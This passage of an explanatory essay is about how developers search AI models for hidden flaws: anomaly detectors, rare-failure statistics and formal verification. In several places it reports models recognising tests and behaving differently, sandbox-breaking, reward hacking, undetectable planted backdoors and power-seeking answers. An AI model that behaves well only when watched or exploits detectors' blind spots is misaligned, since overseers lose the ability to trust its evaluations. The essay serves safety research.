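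Anthropic did the feature comparison itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, also examined the model, but the card reports their tests separately.

Later cards describe a wider range of interpretability tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE entries alongside attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and monitored entries for reward hacking, deception, awareness of being tested and distress. Someone chose those concepts in advance, so this is a defined-class inspection, though an open search would use the same dictionary.

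The problem raised by the 2025 comparison has grown. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model that UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design had tested before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

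Comparisons that rely on test inputs are less reliable if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, because it may behave differently when tested. Similarly, readings taken only while a bridge is closed don't show how it responds to traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so features were not the reason here either. METR's outside testing for that card examined the model's ability to automate AI research. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low".

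### Anomalies in single inputs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check whether a particular input makes it work in an unusual way. In this method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers record the model's activations on inputs they trust, and a detector scores each new input by how much its activations differ from that record. In principle, the detector could flag a hidden behaviour the first time an input triggered it, even if nobody had imagined the behaviour.

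*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests such detectors on models trained to behave differently on some inputs. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, one detector scored 0.81 with a model from Mistral but only 0.57 with a model from Meta. Two other detectors scored 0.50 with the Mistral model.

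Those detectors could use the new inputs as a batch, but a detector for a live service would have to score each input as it arrived. One detector of that kind reached 0.73 with the Mistral model at its best layer and averaged 0.55 over all layers. A developer who didn't already know which inputs were anomalous couldn't tell which layer was best.

Even a detector that achieved 0.81 would be hard to use. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag 1 percent of normal inputs will catch about 14 percent of anomalous ones. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them trigger a hidden behaviour, the detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch about 14 of the 100.

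As with the footbridge in the heatwave, many of the false alarms would come from unusual inputs, such as requests about yesterday's news or requests in a rare dialect. The developer could add those inputs to the trusted set, but any harmful behaviour they triggered would then become part of the record of normal behaviour.

### Flaws that leave no difference

Comparing two states won't reveal a flaw present in both. The macro-zone in the Air France fan hub had been there since the hub was forged, so engineers who used the new hub as their reference would have treated the macro-zone as normal. They could still have noticed the crack that grew from it. The first of the 2007 axioms is that all materials have inherent flaws, and the early checkpoint of a language model has them too.

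Researchers can move the reference further back, for example to the model before any post-training, but they will find many more harmless differences. When Anthropic compared checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ordinary chat questions, the largest changes were mostly about the layout of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human". If a flaw comes from the original training text, every checkpoint from post-training has it.

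GPT-4o already had the toxic persona feature before the harmful fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues found it by looking for features whose activity had changed. Researchers using a crosscoder might have missed it if they had read only the entries that seemed new. For example, both models might use the feature equally when reading a villain's lines in a novel and differ only when answering users. If the crosscoder's training text contained far more novels than answers, R would be close to 0.5 and the entry would look shared.

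A ranking also shows only the largest changes. The toxic persona was one of the ten entries that most strongly controlled misalignment, and it had the tenth-largest increase. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a reviewer who read only a top-ten list would have missed them. Because the ranking uses averages, a small change in formatting on every token can outrank a large change on a few rare tokens.

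Someone also has to decide which changes are harmful. In Anthropic's financial crime scenarios, the entry for sexual role-play rose most. The researchers used their own judgement, perhaps rightly, to leave it out of the four entries they singled out for study. A rise in the entry for fake or suspicious content could equally mean that a model has become better at recognising fraud or at recognising when it is being audited. The researchers could investigate that entry's effect because they already had tests for blackmail, sabotage and other misconduct. If a change led to a kind of harm that nobody had a test for, its entry might still appear in the ranking, but the researchers would have only its label to judge it by.

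## Estimating how much a search has missed

A developer who has tested a model and fixed the problems she found will want to know how much her search missed. Statisticians can estimate this from the results of the search, provided the unseen problems resemble, in some stated way, the ones the search could have found.

### A million trials without a failure

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a developer tests it on n requests drawn independently from the mix that users will send. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5 percent. So if she sees no failures, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and NASA's figure of 29 cracks comes from the same reasoning.

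After a million clean trials, the upper limit is three failures per million requests. If users then send a billion requests, the model could still fail about 3,000 times. To bring that number down to three, the developer would need a billion clean trials.

She also needs a fresh request for each trial, because a million answers to one request can put an upper limit on the failure rate only for that request. But testing each request once can make a model look safer than it is. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer on one try and a harmful answer on another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000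 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the term "hidden failure" for a request that gets five acceptable answers and then fails under further sampling. Five acceptable answers are weak evidence about a request, because the chance of a bad answer could still be as high as 45 percent. That figure comes from the exact calculation, since the rule of three is too rough for so few samples.

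### Types that appear only once

The rule of three is for tests that found nothing. More often the tests find several kinds of failure, the developer fixes them, and she wants to know how likely she is to meet a kind she hasn't seen. I. J. Good published a method for questions like this in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

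chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of cases so far and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. With 10,000 cases and 40 types seen once, the chance is about 0.4 percent.

This works because any of the 10,000 cases could have arrived last. The last case would have been a new type only if no other case shared its type, which is true of 40 of them. The next case should be about as likely to be new, provided that all the cases are independent draws from the same source.

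Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen types the missing mass. McAllester and Ortiz proved a limit on how far the estimate can be from the missing mass, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates it. With 10,000 cases, the limit at 95 percent confidence is about 5 percentage points, so the missing mass could be more than 5 percent when the estimate is 0.4 percent. The limit holds for every possible distribution, and the estimate is usually much closer. But to guarantee an error below 0.4 percentage points, a developer would need about 1.6 million cases.

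The developer can't work out from the missing mass how many types she has missed. A thousand types that each turn up four times in a million cases would give roughly the results in the example, and so would a hundred million far rarer types. Ecologists face the same problem with undiscovered species, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these ideas to machine learning, cites a lower bound by Chao. In its usual form, the bound is f₁² / 2f₂, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If ten types had appeared twice, the developer should expect at least 80 unseen types, and there is no corresponding upper bound.

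Software engineers have used the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzers, which are programs that feed generated inputs to another program to make it crash or misbehave. The paper treats each input as an animal caught in a rainforest and each behaviour the input triggers, such as a path through the code, as a species. If vulnerabilities count as species too, the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability can't exceed the chance that it reveals any new species. The engineer can therefore estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk even when the fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities.

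Real fuzzers don't draw inputs independently, because they concentrate on inputs like those that led to earlier discoveries. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and still found reasonably low bias. But the estimates cover only vulnerabilities that the fuzzer's inputs can reach and the monitoring software can detect.

In an open search, a reviewer could count species instead of failures. She would sort all of a language model's answers into types, harmful or not, and estimate the chance that the next answer belongs to a new type. A new kind of harm would often be a new type, so she wouldn't have to know in advance that it was harmful. But if the model sometimes wrote code with a concealed security hole, she might file it under "working code" and not count it as a new type.

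Her estimate also depends on how finely she divides the answers. If she decides that 30 of the 40 types seen once are variants of common types, her estimate of the missing mass falls from 0.4 to 0.1 percent, although the model hasn't changed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by their wording, which counts paraphrases as separate types and makes the estimate too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but if every answer is its own type, the estimate is 100 percent.

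*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) adapts the idea to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The developer must judge whether each test session contains a failure and whether that failure differs from all earlier ones. The second judgement doesn't require a fixed list of types. For example, she could count a failure as new if none of the fixes she has already made would have prevented it.

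Li and colleagues mainly address the problem that developers look at the results as they go. A developer who checks an ordinary 95 percent limit after every session and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances to be misled by a lucky run, and will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues construct a limit that holds at all times simultaneously. They imagine a gambler who bets that new kinds of failure will be rarer than some proposed rate. If the rate were that high, the gambler would be unlikely to win much, so large winnings are grounds for rejecting that rate. On records of real coding sessions, this method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking.

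### What two audits have in common

Another approach compares independent searches of the same thing. Suppose two audits of a model find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. The second audit found half of the first audit's 20 flaws, so it seems to catch about half of what is there. If its own 15 flaws are half of the total, the model has 30. Together the auditors found 25, which leaves 5. In general,

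total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each audit and m is the number found by both. Ecologists call this capture and recapture, because they use it with animals that they catch, mark and release.

Software engineers use the method to decide whether to continue inspecting a document or program. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), they need at least four inspectors to get suitable estimates. With two, a small change in the number of flaws both find can change the estimate greatly. If the audits had shared only one flaw, the estimate would have been 300.

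The formula assumes that finding a flaw in one audit makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other. Suppose the model has another 20 flaws that neither audit can detect. They appear on neither list, so the counts stay at 20, 15 and 10 and the estimate stays at 30. But the model has 50 flaws, and the auditors have missed 25 instead of 5.

A milder version of the problem is probably more common. Suppose each of two audits has an 80 percent chance of finding any one of 20 easy flaws and a 10 percent chance of finding any one of 40 hard ones. Each audit will find about 20 flaws, and about 13 will be on both lists, mostly easy ones. The estimate will be about 30, half the true number. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow for differences between bugs and between the people looking for them. These can improve the estimate if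 auditors at least occasionally find the hard flaws, but they can't reveal flaws that no auditor could find.

The two companies that inspected the American Airlines disk with ultrasound shared a blind spot like this. Repeated audits by copies of one AI agent are likely to share blind spots too. Auditors could use very different methods to avoid this, but if one method finds mainly bad code and the other mainly bad advice, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high.

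### Forecasting from the worst requests

These three tools work for rainforests and computer programs as well as for language models. With language models, researchers can also measure how close a model came to failing. A request that got a harmless answer may have had a one in ten chance of getting a harmful one, or a one in ten million chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict what will happen with many more requests.

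They estimate the chance p of the harmful answer for each test request, and then look at how the largest values grow with the number of requests. They expect −ln p for the worst request to fall by a constant factor each time the number of requests is multiplied by ten. The following invented example has a factor of two:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance of a harmful answer |
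|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who tried 1,000 requests once each would probably see nothing wrong. She could extend the trend from the first two rows to predict that some request among 100,000 would get a harmful answer about one time in seven. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest-risk requests in the test set.

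Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

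Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. They also forecast whether a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the option a model picks from two written ones may not match what it would do by itself.

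### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a random input would make a very small language model, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular token. The probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, usually too few for the token to appear even once.

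One solution is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose the token appears on one input in ten million, and the new distribution makes the inputs that produce it 100,000 times as common. The token then appears about once in 100 samples. The researchers count each appearance as 1/100,000 of one, which brings the estimate back to one in ten million.

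Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability from the model's activations without finding any such inputs. They split each activation vector into two parts and assumed that the parts vary independently. If the output requires an unusual value of each part, and each value occurs once in 10,000 inputs, both should occur together about once in 100 million. They combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

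Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling. But the researchers had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer wouldn't have those answers. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and estimated zero, while the activation method tended to overestimate.

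Parulekar and Liu propose another method that works on activations. It keeps the vectors that come closest to producing the token, varies them, and repeats until some of them produce it. If one vector in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is one in a billion. On the same small models, their estimates were less biased than those of the earlier activation method. The earlier method still scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. A safety reviewer might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

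Researchers have had more success with larger models when they fix the request and estimate how often the model answers it harmfully. Angell and colleagues add a direction to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works best for harms that the added direction makes more common. Researchers have to choose that direction beforehand.

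Angell and colleagues' estimates changed a great deal with the wording of a request. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance to 19 percent. A low estimate for one request is therefore poor evidence that the risk is low for similar requests. Angell and colleagues could still predict the highest risk in a collection of rewordings from a random 30 percent of it. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the remaining 70 percent was little more than twice as large as the sample and would have included other rewordings of the same questions.

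### Frequency, severity and recognition

All these methods estimate how often something happens or how many cases of it there are, but not how bad it is. The 3,000 failures that the rule of three allows in a billion uses could be 3,000 clumsy sentences or 3,000 deleted databases. A developer can estimate the harm from types of failure she has seen. She can put an upper bound on the probability of an unseen type, but she can't estimate its expected harm without knowing how severe it would be.

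Some methods do measure severity for a specified behaviour. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score each response by the computing resources it uses and focus their tests on increasingly severe cases. They estimated the probability of severe cases in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But they had to define severity in advance, so this is a defined-class inspection.

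The methods also count only the failures that a person or program recognises. If this judge detects half of all failures, a million clean trials limit the rate to about six per million instead of three. If it detects one in a thousand, the limit is about 3,000 per million, and if it never detects some kind of failure, the trials set no limit on that kind. Most of these studies use another language model or a simple rule as the judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm they don't detect. Li and colleagues extend their method to use a cheap, imperfect judge for some of the sessions, but they still need correct labels for others, which nobody can supply for a kind of failure that no expert can recognise.

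### When use differs from testing

Every estimate so far also depends on where the inputs come from. Suppose a developer runs a million tests without a failure, but only 1,000 of them are in Welsh. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent for the failure rate in Welsh. If a tenth of the billion requests from users are in Welsh, the model could fail on 300,000 of them, 100 times the total she expected for all languages. If none of the tests had been in Welsh, she would have no upper limit for the failure rate in Welsh.

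Li and colleagues can correct for a difference like this if the developer knows what it is. She may know how many Welsh speakers will use the model, but she can't correct for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, and suggest using past requests or a small public trial to make this roughly true. They also warn that people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from an artificial distribution, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how often users will encounter the problem.

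A more serious problem arises if the model can distinguish tests from real requests that look the same to the developer. Suppose a model recognises 99.9 percent of a million tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use. Even if it passes all of them, it could still fail on 0.3 percent of real requests, or 3 million in a billion. The developer doesn't know which tests the model recognised, so she would calculate a limit of 3,000 in a billion. More tests of the same kind would lower her calculated limit much faster than they added real evidence. Anthropic's findings about Claude Sonnet 5 make this a practical concern.

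Wu and Hilton suggest a way around this for rare-output estimation. Researchers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to everything the model could encounter in use, including any clues that would lead it to treat an input as real use rather than a test. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action under that distribution. They would have to define "catastrophic" strictly enough that the model couldn't produce such an action by accident on a strange input.

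If one in a trillion sampled inputs were realistic, and the model acted catastrophically on one in a thousand of those, researchers would need to detect a probability of one in 10¹⁵, a million times smaller than the smallest that Wu and Hilton tested. Importance sampling might fail here because it would have to find an input realistic enough to trigger the catastrophic behavior. A method based on activations wouldn't need to find one, but researchers have so far tested those methods only on networks with up to four layers and outputs one token long.

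## What can be proved about a network

None of these estimates rules out a failure on an input that nobody sampled. Engineers use formal verification to try to rule out such failures. They write down a property that a network should have on every input in some set, and a program tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

The set can be infinite. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it might contain every image that differs from a particular picture of a 7 by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property might be that the network always answers 7. A million successful tests on such images would limit how high the failure rate could be, but a proof would show that it is zero.

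### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a pump from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and adds their outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method follows the range of possible values through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y is at most 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove or disprove the property.

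The bound is loose because h₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ is 1, while h₂ can reach 1 only if x₂ is 0. The engineers can tighten it by splitting the inputs into two sets. If x₂ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 1.5 and h₂ at most 1. If x₂ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 0.5. The total is at most 2.5 in both cases, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs with a few additions.

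Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. So h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and adding h₁ gives

y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

which is at most 2.5, without any splitting. The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like this one with splitting where the bounds are too loose.

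Verification is a defined-class inspection, because the engineers had to choose the limit of 2.5 before they could prove anything. Unlike any ultrasonic procedure, it is complete within its class. A proof rules out every violation of the limit, however small and whatever its cause. But it can't reveal that the pump should have stopped when the two sensors disagreed if nobody thought to require that.

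The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the trouble this caused the organisers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the stated limits by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against a proof only if it exactly satisfies the specification when the organisers run it on a fixed software set-up. Very close cases may still give different results on another machine.

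### What verification costs

Splitting by neuron gives the exact answer for the pump. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₁, and otherwise y = x₁ + x₂, so the true maximum is 2. But each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases. Tools skip most of them by discarding any group of cases that a quickly computed bound already settles, but they can't always do so.

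Any verification tool will probably be slow on some networks. If inputs are 0 or 1, then 1 − x computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and these two operations are enough to build a network for any logical formula. A tool that could always decide quickly whether some input makes such a network output 1 would also quickly solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

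When a property fails on some inputs, engineers may also want to know which inputs are safe. If the pump's limit were 1.5, about 72 percent of the possible readings would be safe. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) describe listing all the safe regions for a given property as #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Their method instead finds part of the safe area, with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Even a complete list would show only where the network satisfies that one property.

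These results concern the worst case, and tools can do much better on particular networks. The 2026 competition allowed at most six hours in total for each set of problems, on one rented machine. Its problems included VGG-16, an image classifier that has about 138 million weights in its standard form. The difficulty also depends on the property and on how widely the inputs can vary, so this doesn't mean that engineers can prove any property they like of a network that large.

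Proving things about language models is harder still. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) aims to prove that a sparse dictionary's reconstructions stay close to a language model's activations when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. A ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has almost ten million versions, so the researchers enclose them all in a continuous set and bound the largest reconstruction error inside it. Unlike an average reconstruction score, this bound covers every input in the set.

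For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the guaranteed error grew in later layers, to a level that Ladner and Althoff think arguably rules out meaningful interpretation. The errors they found by searching for bad inputs grew as well, so looseness in the proof doesn't explain the growth. Retraining one dictionary to make it easier to verify cut the guaranteed error by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. GPT-2's own sensitivity may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word changed its predicted next token 21 percent of the time.

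They verified each layer separately because current tools can't follow a set of inputs through the whole model. Their results therefore apply to a set of activations constructed at each layer, and even together they don't prove anything about the model's answers.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Formal verifiers usually work from a network's weights, with no information about what its parts do. If interpretability researchers correctly understand how a network solves its task, they should be able to check the network with less effort. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest.

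There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. That gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. By studying the weights, the researchers found that each model pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs that the accuracy is at least some value:

| Proof | Calculations | Average proven accuracy |
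|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 percent |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 percent |
| Use more of the explanation to group inputs together | 2 million | 70.2 percent |
| The same, without a trick for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9 percent |

The second proof uses the fact that a model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. The third saves more checks by treating many of these simpler sequences as if they were the worst in their group. The models are equally accurate in every row, but the proven accuracy falls because a shorter proof has to count more correct answers as possibly wrong.

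Gross and colleagues set the parts of the model that they can't explain to whatever values would do the most damage. This is much stricter than adding the error back, as circuit researchers can do. In a compact proof, unexplained parts weaken the guarantee until someone explains them or shows that they can't matter. The researchers still have to define a correct answer, but they don't have to guess what might cause errors.

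The worst case can be far from what actually happens. Suppose a model has 100 unexplained parts, each of which adds 1 to the correct answer's score or subtracts 1 from it, and the correct answer starts with a lead of 50. If the parts are unrelated, they will wipe out the lead on fewer than one input in a million. A proof that doesn't account for how the parts combine must allow for all 100 subtracting at once, so it can't guarantee that any answer is correct. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified three matrices separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

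### Longer explanations and larger models

Later researchers extended the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn how to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of how such networks work, but neither led to a useful proof. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used their own explanation to design a check that ran three times faster than trying every pair and proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks.

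Proofs can therefore help settle which explanation is better, because a vague or mistaken one makes a poor shortcut. For the other 55 percent of networks, however, a weak bound may mean either that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof is too loose.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. These networks approximate an integral, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. The aim is a check whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than their product.

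People wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, here a single dictionary that covers many layers of one model. If the dictionary's reconstruction is off by at most ε at one layer, the error at the next is at most

K × ε + the new error at that layer

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. With K at 3 and a new error of 0.1 at each layer, the limit after ten layers is nearly 3,000. The actual error might be tiny, but the proof can't assume so.

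Part of the new error arises because features that affect the same neuron have a combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap. In a 33-million-parameter model, the strongest feature's average share of the total at each neuron rose from 30 to 80 percent, while the reconstruction loss rose by only about 20 percent. This gave meaningful bounds within some layers but not for the whole model. The result also supports the objection that reviewers can't judge features one at a time, since the effects of combinations here are large enough to make the proof fail.

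### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety theory, wants to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights when a proof is infeasible. Its researchers use heuristic arguments, which assume that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason for a connection. In the example with 100 unexplained parts, a heuristic argument would estimate fewer than one error in a million, whereas a proof could guarantee nothing. If someone later finds that the parts are connected, the researchers revise the estimate.

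This differs from testing. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, illustrates the difference with prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. She checks 1,000 at random and finds that 520 do. A sampling estimate would be 52 percent. A heuristic estimate starts at 50 percent and assumes that the checked numbers are no evidence about the others, so it rises only to 50.000002 percent.

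Ignoring evidence like this would often be foolish, but ARC wants estimates that don't depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere.

The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights. They describe the distribution of values at each layer by its averages, its correlations and some finer details, and calculate how the layer's operations change them. For instance, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate without running the network that its average output after ReLU is about 0.4.

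On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method gave more accurate estimates than sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the error. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But the method gets worse as networks get deeper, and its accuracy is an average over random weights. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so assuming that they are unrelated is much riskier in a trained network.

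The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it at each training step. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve the estimation methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

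According to the personal account, ARC also lacks a non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to identify a network's structure and use it to correct an estimate. Nobody has turned ARC's idea for detecting anomalies into a precise conjecture, and its researchers have recently spent little time on what behaviour the estimates should reward.

In *returning to arc*, ARC's new executive director describes two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which he gives less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary, and that a failure might well become clear within a year.

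Even if the programme succeeds, its estimates won't be guarantees. An estimate is least reliable when parts that look unrelated act together on a rare input, and a hidden flaw could work that way.

### Hard in the worst case

A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output has a finite number of possible conversations, so in principle someone could run them all. The theorems about programs that no method can analyse don't rule this out, because they concern programs that may run forever or use unlimited memory. They might apply to an AI agent that can keep working and storing files indefinitely.

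In practice, running every possible prompt would take far too much computation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Even after running them all, someone would still have to judge which answers were harmful.

A clever inspection might avoid most of that work, but no method does so for every possible network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain deliberately planted behaviours. Reviewers therefore can't promise to find every flaw in a network from an untrusted supplier, however good their tools become.

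This result may not apply to networks that developers train in the ordinary way, because it depends on someone choosing how to hide the behaviour, and no one is hiding an accidental flaw. Kaneko (2026) makes a related argument in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If such an attacker teaches a model to misbehave whenever an input satisfies some secret rule, the model has learned that rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore learn the rule by running the same training.

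Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument, since no attack both worked well and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour. A reviewer in an open search has none, and may not know there is a behaviour to look for. Kaneko's claim covers only reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists.

Nobody has proved that ordinary training produces only flaws that an efficient search can find. Training could make a flaw obscure without anyone intending it. This is one reason ARC wants to record a network's structure as it appears throughout training, when it may be easier to recognise than in the finished weights.

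### The guarantees that remain

Developers can still obtain several kinds of guarantee, if they can state the claim precisely enough:

| Method | Possible claim | What the claim is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The pump's speed never exceeds 2.5 | The limit, and readings between 0 and 1 |
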